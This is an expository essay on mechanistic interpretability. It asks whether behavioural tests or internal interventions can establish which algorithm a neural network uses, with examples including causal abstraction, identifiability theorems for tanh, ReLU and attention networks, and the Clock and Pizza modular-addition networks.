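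Deleting the carry might also produce 75, if the model treats a missing carry as zero. The reverse swap helps rule out that researchers merely damaged the model. If they insert the carry from 47 + 38 into 42 + 31, a model that uses column addition should answer 83. Damage might make a model lose a ten, but it would be unlikely to make the model add exactly one extra ten.

The example is idealised. Researchers who looked inside a small network trained on modular addition found that it added by composing rotations of a circle. But the same reasoning applies to any proposed step. Researchers need to say what the state records and what the answer would be if it recorded something else.

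### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this test into a general definition. Let *A* be a proposed algorithm and *V* one of its intermediate results, such as the carry. Let *N* be the model and *h* the internal state that researchers match to *V*. For two inputs *x* and *x*′, the model matches the algorithm if

*N*(*x*; *h* ← *h*(*x*′)) = *A*(*x*; *V* ← *V*(*x*′)).

The left side is the model's answer to *x* when *h* has the value it takes on *x*′. The right side is the algorithm's answer to *x* when *V* has the value it takes on *x*′. The equation has to hold for every pair of inputs. If the algorithm has several intermediate results, it also has to hold when researchers swap several of them at once, taking each from a different input.

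When *x*′ equals *x*, the swap changes nothing, and the equation requires only that the model and the algorithm give the same answer. An ordinary behavioural test therefore checks only a small part of the definition. The definition is also less demanding than Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, because it allows the model to have many states with no counterpart in the algorithm.

Real models rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the proportion of swaps on which the model and the algorithm agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. This figure needs a baseline. Two randomly chosen sums of numbers from 0 to 99 have the same carry from the units column 50.5 per cent of the time, and in those cases swapping the carry should leave the answer unchanged. In a model that adds correctly, a state with no influence on the answer would therefore score 50.5 per cent. Researchers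 can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer.

### The case for combining behavioural and internal studies

Internal evidence is especially useful when a behavioural result has two good explanations. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) distinguish performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, its capacity to do well under fair conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf observe that psychologists draw conclusions about people's competence from both success and failure, whereas language model researchers draw conclusions about competence only from failure. They argue that this asymmetry suggests a bias unless there is a good justification for it.

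One of their examples concerns letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. One group of researchers found that language models could match or surpass average human performance on these puzzles. Another group found that performance fell when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that a shuffled alphabet makes the solver count positions, which language models do badly without tools. Poor analogical reasoning and poor counting would both produce wrong answers on the shuffled puzzles, though they are failures at different steps.

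Sometimes the obstacle is inside the model, as when a network training on modular addition has formed a general procedure but memorised answers still interfere with its outputs on new sums. A tester at that stage would see the network fail and might conclude that it had learned no general procedure. Millière and Rathkopf answer the objection that such an easily overridden procedure is a fragile sort of competence by arguing that researchers can isolate the procedure from the interfering process. They still regard careful behavioural experiments as the main way to find failures, and recommend internal studies for deciding between explanations of those failures.

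They also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the tendency to treat any substantial difference from human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality. Suppose a model has learned a general algorithm for addition that differs from the one people use. The model can add, perhaps better than people do, so failing to find a carrying step inside it would be evidence about how it adds, not evidence that it can't.

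Millière and Rathkopf note that researchers can decode a feature or circuit from a large network even when it contributes little to what the network does. Researchers who expect to find human steps may therefore find them even if the network barely relies on them. To address this, Millière and Rathkopf propose using findings about mechanisms to revise the initial description of the task, so that the human method is only a starting point for the search.

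### Many explanations of one small network

Even complete access to a network may not be enough to determine which algorithm it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check a very large number of explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

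Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first condition holds. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, and outputs 1 if either condition holds. These algorithms perform different subtasks but produce the same output for every input.

To search for explanations, Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

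They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that passed the swapping test every time. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

These figures do not mean that the network runs thousands of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They also accept a circuit if its outputs are correct, so their check on circuits has the same weakness as behavioural tests of whole models. The more serious result for claims about subtasks is that two different algorithms both passed the swapping test. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

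The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. But networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases in which rival algorithms could differ.

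It is therefore hard to predict what would happen in a large language model, which has far more neurons but also performs far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, so the problem is not confined to the tiniest networks. They argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in large models needs to show why.

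### Translations that do the work themselves

The swapping test depends on how researchers find the state to swap. A model is unlikely to keep the carry in a single neuron, so researchers use a mathematical function to convert the activations into a new set of numbers, swap some of those numbers, and convert the result back into activations. Most studies allow only linear functions, which typically do no more than rotate or reflect the space of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without that restriction.

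Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, given a few assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text. Every layer of the network must keep different inputs distinguishable and, for each possible answer, have some state that leads to it. The network must also have enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable for modern networks but acknowledge that some can fail.

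Addition roughly illustrates why the result holds. A model could add correctly without computing a carry. Its activations would still distinguish 47 + 38 from every other problem, so a complicated enough translation could map them to the label "carry 1". When researchers change the label to "carry 0", the reverse translation can select activations that make the rest of the model output 75. The swap then has the predicted effect even though the translation, not the model, computes the carry.

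Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on unfinished sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their proposed algorithm has one intermediate result, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a complicated translation, this algorithm perfectly matched models that could not do the task because their weights were still random.

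Some results suggest that researchers can detect a false match. When Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on names they had not used to find it, the match broke down. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and they improved roughly as the model learned the task. This makes linear translations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. In some cases even a linear translation scored higher on the task than the model, which suggests that the translation had also learned some of the task.

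The result resembles Anderson's argument that one theory of mental images can mimic another by translating back and forth. Pylyshyn's answer was to fix the mind's basic operations in advance. Interpretability researchers can similarly decide which translations to allow before they look for a match, but they need some reason beyond a successful match to think that the model stores information in the form they have allowed.

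### Why interpretability needs behaviour

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal studies depend on behavioural ones. They discuss attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. To find beliefs, researchers often train a probe to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Friedman and Duede object that the probe might instead track what experts widely believe, because labelling statements by expert belief would give mostly the same labels. One such probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed when other researchers tested it on negated ones.

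They also doubt that a probe could distinguish believing a statement from accepting it for practical purposes. An engineer may accept that a bridge will be overloaded, and design for that, without believing it. Philosophers tell the two apart by what people do in different situations, since acceptance varies with the practical stakes and belief responds to evidence. To apply this distinction to a model, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe its behaviour.

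Friedman and Duede draw on a 2017 article in which John Krakauer and colleagues made a similar argument about neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. A more detailed example is the weakly electric fish, which locates objects by producing an electric field. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They did not realise until they observed the fish catching prey that these wide signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

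Friedman and Duede recommend testing a hypothesis across different prompts, tools and conversations, using severe tests that it would almost certainly fail if it were false. They do not reject interpretability, and they accept that a behavioural result in one context may not hold in another.

Their criticism is mainly about decoding, which supporters of internal evidence already regard as insufficient. Belief is also a harder case than carrying, because philosophers define belief partly by how it affects behaviour in many situations, while a carry only has to contribute to the sum. Still, some of the argument applies to subtasks. Researchers need behavioural evidence to decide which inputs to study, since a model might recall the answers to short sums and carry only in long ones. A swap on short sums would then miss the carrying, just as the wide signals failed to reveal the filter in the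 fish.

The swapping test is also partly behavioural, because researchers learn the effect of replacing the carry from the model's answer, "75". Supporters of internal evidence are still right that someone has to intervene on the intermediate state.

### Is the remaining uncertainty smaller or only different?

Several possible machines could have produced the same set of answers, and behavioural evidence does not show which one did. Even when researchers can examine a machine completely, the internal evidence does not settle which of several descriptions fits it.

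With sensible limits on translation, looking inside leaves less uncertainty than behaviour does in one respect. An algorithm must give the right ordinary answers to pass the swapping test, and the test can also rule out algorithms that give those answers. For example, swapping the relevant states should produce 75 if the model uses column addition, but 73 if it uses partial sums. Kumar and colleagues could likewise tell their two skull networks apart by their activations, although the pictures were practically the same.

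Without those limits, this advantage disappears, because if every algorithm with the right outputs passes the swapping test, as Sutter and colleagues proved under their assumptions, the test rules out nothing that ordinary answers had not already ruled out. Researchers who look inside the network must also establish a location and a translation, whereas behavioural testers need only an algorithm. Many of the competing explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted may differ only in location, which matters little to someone who wants to know whether the network performs a certain subtask.

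Researchers who look inside a model also have remedies that behavioural testers lack. They can choose a simple form of translation in advance and test it on new inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. If two explanations pass these checks, both may be true. For example, two groups of neurons in a network could compute XOR by different algorithms and both contribute to the answer. The network would then perform the subtasks of both algorithms.

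Only people with the model's weights and enough time can use these remedies. Barez and colleagues report that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token, so behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains difficult to analyse. Millière and Buckner add that developers of leading commercial models often keep the weights private. Outside evaluators without special access then have to rely on behavioural tests, even if they accept that an intervention would give better evidence.

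## When outputs mathematically fix the inner workings

The sceptical argument starts from the fact that many algorithms compute the same function. This matters most when any system might have produced the outputs, but testers usually know something about the system in advance. For example, they may know that it has a limited number of internal states or that it is a certain kind of neural network. Mathematicians have proved that in some of these cases only one system could have produced the outputs, apart from trivial differences.

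### Machines with few states

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published a study of machines with finitely many internal states. In a simple version, a machine has some buttons and a light. Each press moves the machine to a new state, which depends on the old state and the button, and the state determines whether the light is on. A tester can press the buttons and watch the light but cannot open the machine.

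Suppose one machine has a button, a light and two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", each press switches its state, and the light is on only in "odd". Another machine counts presses from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0. Its light is on only in states 1 and 3.

| Presses so far | State of the parity machine | State of the counter | Light on both machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | off |
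| 1 | odd | 1 | on |
| 2 | even | 2 | off |
| 3 | odd | 3 | on |
| 4 | even | 0 | off |

The lights agree after any number of presses, so no experiment can tell the machines apart. But the counter performs a subtask that the parity machine never does. It tracks the remainder when the number of presses is divided by four, and its light depends on that remainder.

Moore also showed that without a limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can establish even the input-output mapping. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes a machine with a light and two buttons, labelled 0 and 1. During an hour of testing, 0 always turns the light off and 1 always turns it on, and the lecturer asks whether the tester can now draw a diagram of the machine's states. A two-state machine would behave this way, but so would one that does something different only after a particular sequence of twenty presses.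 An hour of random presses, one per second, would have about a 1 in 300 chance of including that sequence.

A limit on the number of states solves this problem. If two machines have at most *n* states each and their lights can ever differ, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 2 presses will make them differ. To see why, divide the states of both machines, at most 2*n* in total, into two groups according to whether the light is on. Then split any group in which the same button sends some members to one group and some to another, and repeat. The first round separates states whose lights can differ after one press, the second separates those that need two presses, and so on. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will either. Since there are two groups at the start and never more than 2*n*, at most 2*n* − 2 rounds can split anything.

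A tester who can restart the machine and knows that it has at most *n* states can therefore learn its whole mapping by trying every sequence of 2*n* − 2 presses. With two buttons, that means 64 sequences for four states and about 275 billion for twenty. A language model running on a computer also has finitely many states, but one megabyte of memory allows 2^8,000,000 of them, so the bound is useless in practice there.

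To infer the machine from its mapping, the tester must also assume that the machine can reach every state from its starting state and that no two states respond identically to every series of presses. Any two machines that meet these conditions and have the same mapping are identical except for the names of their states. The counter fails the second condition because states 0 and 2 always respond alike, but the tester can't discover this from the light. The tester therefore needs some other reason to assume that the machine has no superfluous states, for example that the designer wanted to save parts.

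A tester can sometimes infer a property of a machine without identifying the whole machine. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) states a condition for neural networks that also applies here. A tester can infer a property from a mapping only if the property is the same for every system in the class with that mapping. Suppose the tester knows only that the parity machine has at most three states. Some of those states might be superfluous, so the tester can't draw the diagram. But tracking a remainder after division by four takes four states, so the tester can conclude that this machine does not track one.

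### Weights that make no difference

For neural networks, the restriction is on the form of the calculation. A standard network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice of function is relu(*x*), which is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise.

Some changes to the weights never affect the output. Units in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) can swap places if they keep their connections. Doubling the weights and constant that feed a relu unit and halving the weights that lead out of it also leaves the output unchanged, because relu(2*x*)/2 = relu(*x*). When *x* is 3, both sides equal 3, and when *x* is −3, both equal 0. Mathematicians call such changes symmetries. No test of outputs can detect them, but they don't matter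 for subtasks. If a unit had the value 1 when there was a carry and 0 otherwise, it would have the value 2 or 0 after the doubling, and it would still record the carry.

For one class of networks, these are almost the only ambiguities. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, studied networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. These networks have no scaling symmetry, but because tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*), reversing the signs of a hidden unit's constant and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Fefferman proved that if two such networks give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer, and the same weights and constants, apart from the order of the hidden units and these sign changes.

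The theorem holds under conditions that almost all choices of weights satisfy. No weight or constant may be zero, the constants within a layer must differ in absolute value, and certain ratios between weights must not be simple fractions. Fefferman and Markel explain in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* why some of these conditions are necessary. If two units in the same layer have identical incoming weights and constants, they always have the same value. The next layer then depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so weights of 3 and 5 have the same effect as 4 and 4.

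The proof extends the network's output from real to complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at regularly spaced points. The infinities produced by each later layer cluster around those of the layer before it. Their pattern therefore shows how many layers and units the network has, and their exact positions determine the weights. Fefferman needed to know only that the network was a tanh network of this kind, not its size.

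### How bends reveal units

Relu networks have a more visible structure, because their outputs consist of straight pieces. Consider a network with one input and the output

*f*(*x*) = 2 relu(*x* − 3) − relu(*x* − 5).

The graph is flat up to 3, then has a slope of 2 between 3 and 5 and a slope of 1 after that. Each bend marks the threshold at which a unit switches on, and the change in slope shows how strongly that unit affects the output.

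In a ReLU network with two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on along a straight line in the plane. A unit in the next layer switches on along a line that bends where it crosses one of these, because the first-layer unit starts or stops contributing to its total there. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proved that these lines generally determine the number of layers and units and the hidden units' weights, up to reordering and scaling. When two lines cross and one bends, the one that bends belongs to the deeper unit, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the units.

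This result also requires every unit to connect to every unit in the next layer, the output to follow a different linear formula on each side of every boundary, and the boundaries of any two connected units to cross. Even then there are exceptions, though randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being among them. The crossing condition can easily fail. For instance, if one unit is active only when another is inactive, a small change to the weight between them may never affect the output. Rolnick and Körding point out that networks with extra ambiguities of this kind are not vanishingly rare.

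Bends can also cancel. For every *x*,

relu(*x*) − relu(−*x*) = *x*.

Both units on the left have their threshold at 0, but their combined graph is a straight line, so the output doesn't show that there are two hidden units. If *x* is the change in a bank balance, one unit records any gain and the other any loss. A network that connects the input directly to the output records neither separately, so the two networks perform different subtasks even though their outputs are identical.

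*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the same identity to construct a pair of networks with equal numbers of units. With inputs *x* and *y*, their outputs are

- relu(*x* + *y* − 2) + relu(−*x* − 1) + relu(−*y* − 1) − 6
- relu(2 − *x* − *y*) + relu(*x* + 1) + relu(*y* + 1) − 10.

When both inputs are 0, both networks return −6, but the three units are all at 0 in one network and at 2, 1 and 1 in the other. Each unit is active exactly where its counterpart is not, so reordering and scaling cannot turn one network into the other. The example works because the contributions of *x* and *y* to the difference between the networks cancel exactly, which would not happen with weights chosen at random.

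Not all exceptions depend on such coincidences. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of possible weights that the outputs determine up to reordering and scaling. But they also constructed a region of weights where this fails even though no smaller version of the network could produce the same outputs. Moore's machines were unique if they had no superfluous states, but ReLU networks with no superfluous units may not be. These theorems don't establish which kind of region training usually ends in.

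### Results for transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which also contain attention layers. An attention layer replaces the list of numbers that represents each token with a weighted average of such lists from across the text. The weights depend on scores, which the layer computes using two tables of numbers called the query and key matrices. Only the product of these matrices affects the scores, so different pairs can give the same scores, just as 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 both give 24.

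*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* counts more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions of this sort in a transformer with 110 million weights, or about 1 per cent. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* proves that, for almost all weights, multi-head attention has no other symmetries except that the attention calculations it runs side by side can be reordered. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* shows that the symmetries change when a transformer encodes the position of each token, as language models commonly do.

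Konda proved that the outputs of a stack of attention layers almost always determine the matrix products in every layer, expressed in terms of the original input. An exception occurs when one layer gives every token the same list of numbers. The next layer can then only average identical lists, so it returns the same list whatever its weights are. Konda gives a three-layer example in which no input-output test could show even whether the last layer's scores are all zero. The theorem covers only stacks of attention layers, but a language model also has ordinary layers of units, as well as connections that carry each token's numbers past a layer unchanged.

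*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) concerns a model's activations, the numbers it computes, rather than its weights. It reports that if two models behave identically and meet some standard conditions, a reversible linear transformation plus a constant converts one model's final-layer activations into the other's. Any quantity that a linear probe can read from one model's final layer can then also be read from the other's. Behaviour therefore constrains part of a model's interior, but this result covers only the last stage before the output, and a model would normally have used any carry by then.

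### Why these theorems do not settle the matter for deployed models

All these results assume that the model belongs to a particular class of networks. Fefferman's theorem shows that no two different tanh networks have the same outputs, but a relu network, a table or a person with a calculator might match a tanh network's outputs arbitrarily closely. The assumption may be hard to check for a commercial model, because its developer may not publish the architecture, and a service that answers arithmetic questions might pass some of the questions to ordinary software.

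The theorems for tanh and relu networks also assume that testers can enter any real number. To find a bend at 3, for example, they could compare the outputs at 2.99, 3 and 3.01. Users of a language model can enter only tokens, so they can't try a value partway between "7" and "8". The model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so testers see its mapping only at scattered points. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 such points, and networks that agree at all of them may differ everywhere in between.

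Outputs also have to be nearly exact. Slightly increasing one outgoing weight of the two units that cancelled gives 1.001 relu(*x*) − relu(−*x*). The graph now bends at 0, so exact outputs would reveal that the network isn't just a direct connection. But for inputs between −10 and 10, the result never differs from *x* by more than 0.01. If the measurements are less precise than that, a tester can't tell whether the network records gains and losses separately or passes the input straight through. When weights are random, exact cancellation has zero probability, but near-cancellation can still occur. In a more extreme case, the two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared drew almost the same picture with very different weights.

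Konda measured the problem in a small attention network with only one unknown number. When random noise in the output had a typical size of 1.6 × 10^−10, the estimate of that number was typically wrong by 0.5 per cent. With noise of 1.6 × 10^−7, the typical error was 131 per cent. Language models often calculate with 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant digits.

Depth makes the problem worse in these networks. Konda calculated how sensitive the outputs are to each layer's query and key matrices when all these matrices are close to zero. Halving them all divides the sensitivity by about 2 for the first layer, 32 for the second, 131,000 for the third and 9 × 10^15 for the fourth. Real transformers have connections that can counteract this effect, and Konda leaves open how common such weak sensitivity is in trained networks. Still, the calculation shows that a theorem about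 exact outputs can be true and give testers almost no help.

Suppose all these obstacles disappeared and the outputs did determine a model's weights. Someone who had derived the weights from behaviour would have internal evidence. They could build a copy of the model, record its activations and swap its states without looking inside the original. This weakens the claim that evidence about subtasks must come from inside the model, because in that case behaviour and knowledge of the architecture would together supply everything there is to find inside.

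But researchers can't read subtasks such as carrying directly from a list of weights, so they would still have to work out which ones the weights perform. They could use the swapping test on the copy, but more than one algorithm might pass it, as happened with the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed a less exact way to narrow the possibilities, which they called the contravariance principle. They argued that for networks of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two networks that succeed at it are more likely to be similar inside. If they are right, success on a hard test is better evidence about a model's internal processes than success on an easy one.

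The main support comes from comparisons between neural networks and brains. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers predicted the activity of brain cells or regions from weighted combinations of a network's units. In vision, hearing and language, networks that did better at their task tended to predict brain activity better. The order of a network's layers often matched the order of brain areas too, with early layers best predicting areas that process signals early. Some networks trained only to classify photographs also developed detectors for edges at particular angles, much like cells in the first visual area of the cortex.

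Comparisons between networks give similar results. In one study, researchers trained image classifiers of the same design from different random weights. At each layer, the units' totals before relu in one network were close to a linear transformation of those in another. The networks differed much more after relu, but their totals at the next layer were again close to linear transformations of each other.

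These findings are correlations, and the principle is not their only possible explanation. Networks can share a design and training pictures as well as the difficulty of their task. Yamins and Nayebi note that even untrained networks often predict brain activity better than chance, though usually less well than trained ones. They also call the original argument informal, since it defined neither the difficulty of a task nor the size of a set of solutions.

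Yamins and Nayebi then prove a version of it. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units in a layer whose relu, or a smooth equivalent, the network needs to do the task. Suppose two networks have activations that are linear transformations of each other at two neighbouring layers. If the task requires the relus of 90 of the 100 units in the earlier layer, then at least 90 units in that layer match individual units in the other network, apart from scale. With further assumptions, a match at the last layer also spreads backwards through the network, one layer at a time. In transformers, individual units match inside the ordinary layers, but not in the running total that passes from one layer to the next.

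This theorem covers much less than the informal principle. The backward spread requires networks without redundant units, and Yamins and Nayebi say that future work must test whether real networks and brains meet that requirement. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the trained networks that Kumar and colleagues examined seemed to compute the same information several times. The theorem also assumes that the networks already match at one or two layers, whereas a behavioural tester sees only their answers.

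Even if few solutions remain, a tester needs to know what they have in common. By Konda's condition, success on a hard task shows that a model carries only if every remaining solution carries. Chess is hard, for example, but chess programs succeed without the general strategic thinking that people had expected it to require. Cao and Yamins could reply that their principle compares only systems of the same size and design, and those programs were not networks that matched a brain in these ways. That is a fair reply, but it means that difficulty alone does not support the inference. The tester also needs to know which other solutions a system of that kind could have found.

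## Arithmetic: equal scores from different algorithms

Researchers have trained many similar networks on modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 10 + 3 = 1, and compared the solutions the networks found. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a "clock" with 59 numbers, from 0 to 58. There are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so testers can check a network's answer to every pair, and only its algorithm remains uncertain.

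### Clock and Pizza

In the networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely, training had arranged the 59 numbers around a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a fixed step. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found networks that use such a circle to add angles. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Clock, and it has three steps:

1. Find the points on the circle for *a* and *b*.
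2. Add their angles. The network does this by multiplying the coordinates of the two points.
3. Give each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is at the combined angle.

Other networks use an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza:

1. Find the same two points.
2. Take the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network needs to find only which pair of opposite "slices" the midpoint is in.
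3. Give each possible answer *c* a score of |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock adds these to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 15° also gives 30°, so the Pizza reaches the same answer, but with a lower score.

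| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Correct answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 + 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

A Pizza with a single circle cannot solve the last sum. Because 2 and 8 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, but the two sums have different answers. Trained networks solve this problem by adding the scores from several circles with different steps, since numbers nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, and the complete network made no mistakes.

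The network's design strongly influenced which algorithm it learned. Attention layers can multiply two inputs, as the Clock requires, while layers of ReLU units can easily compute the absolute values that the Pizza requires. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network could use attention and found a fairly sharp boundary, with mostly Pizzas on one side and mostly Clocks on the other. Every network in this comparison scored 100 per cent on the validation sums, so accuracy could not distinguish the two algorithms.

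### A test that uses the scores

In a Pizza, but not in a Clock, the score for the correct answer should depend on *a* − *b*. To measure this, Zhong and colleagues grouped the sums by *a* − *b* and divided the spread of correct-answer scores within the groups by the overall spread. A ratio near 0 means that *a* − *b* almost completely determines the score. The ratio was 0.17 for their main Pizza network and 0.85 for their main Clock network.

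This test is behavioural if a network's output includes its scores, which it converts into probabilities. Someone who saw only the probabilities could run a similar test, because the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. In a Pizza, that difference also shrinks when the midpoint is near the centre. Someone who saw only the chosen answers could not tell from 3,481 correct ones which algorithm the network used.

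The scores were also among the first evidence that some networks were not using the Clock, before Zhong and colleagues described the Pizza. But the scores could not identify the Pizza by themselves, because a family of procedures produces the same pattern. Zhong and colleagues proved that any procedure that takes a weighted sum of the two points' coordinates, treating both inputs alike, produces a factor that depends on *a* − *b* in this way.

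The test also assumes that the network arranges numbers in circles, which Zhong and colleagues checked by looking inside the network. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks used circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and they left most of those algorithms unexplained. A tester who applied the ratio to such a network might call it a Clock or a Pizza when it was neither.

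### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of the same algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

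In the networks, the lists are approximate. Each neuron's response rises and falls in a wave as the input goes round the circle, so it is strongest for certain numbers and weaker for those near them in the wave. Neurons with different frequencies respond most strongly to different sets of numbers, and the correct answer is the number that is in all the sets.

McCracken and colleagues trained Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention, with one to four layers. Simple waves closely matched the first-layer neurons in all three types. In most settings, replacing the neurons' values with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy, although later layers of the transformers needed more complicated waves. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of positions on the clock, as their theory predicted.

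They accept that Clocks and Pizzas differ in detail, but compare them to two programs that search a network of points in the same order and store the list of points to visit differently. Whether these count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes, as Blass and colleagues argued about Euclid's algorithm. Both kinds of neural network narrow down the answer using several waves, but only the Pizza computes a midpoint along the way. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesises that the networks compute the same mapping through different intermediate representations.

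The example therefore still works for subtasks, but it is weaker as an example of two unrelated algorithms. McCracken and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the shared solution belongs to Marr's computational level, but this understates their finding. A lookup table could do modular addition without any waves, so they learned something about how these networks add when they found that all of them combine waves.

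### Heuristics and helices in language models

Language models learn addition along with everything else in their training text, and researchers disagree about how to describe the result. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B in most detail, along with the larger Llama3-70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. These models read each short number as a single token rather than digit by digit.

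Nikankin and colleagues swapped internal states between problems, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, to find the parts of the model that affected the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of each layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules, which they call heuristics. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Many neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, the answer to 226 − 68, so no single neuron has to identify it.

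To test whether the model uses these rules, they switched off all the neurons that follow a given rule. On problems covered by the rule, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons in each layer whose rules applied to a problem brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less.

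This is good evidence that the neurons matter for the problems their rules cover. It is harder to say how much each rule contributes, because other parts of a model can take over the work of a part that researchers have switched off, as in cases described in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, which they acknowledge may have biased the description.

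Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correctly, respectively. Each model's internal representation of a number fits a generalised helix. One part of it increases steadily with the number, while other parts trace circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 38 and 48 therefore share a position on the circle with period 10 but not on the one with period 100.

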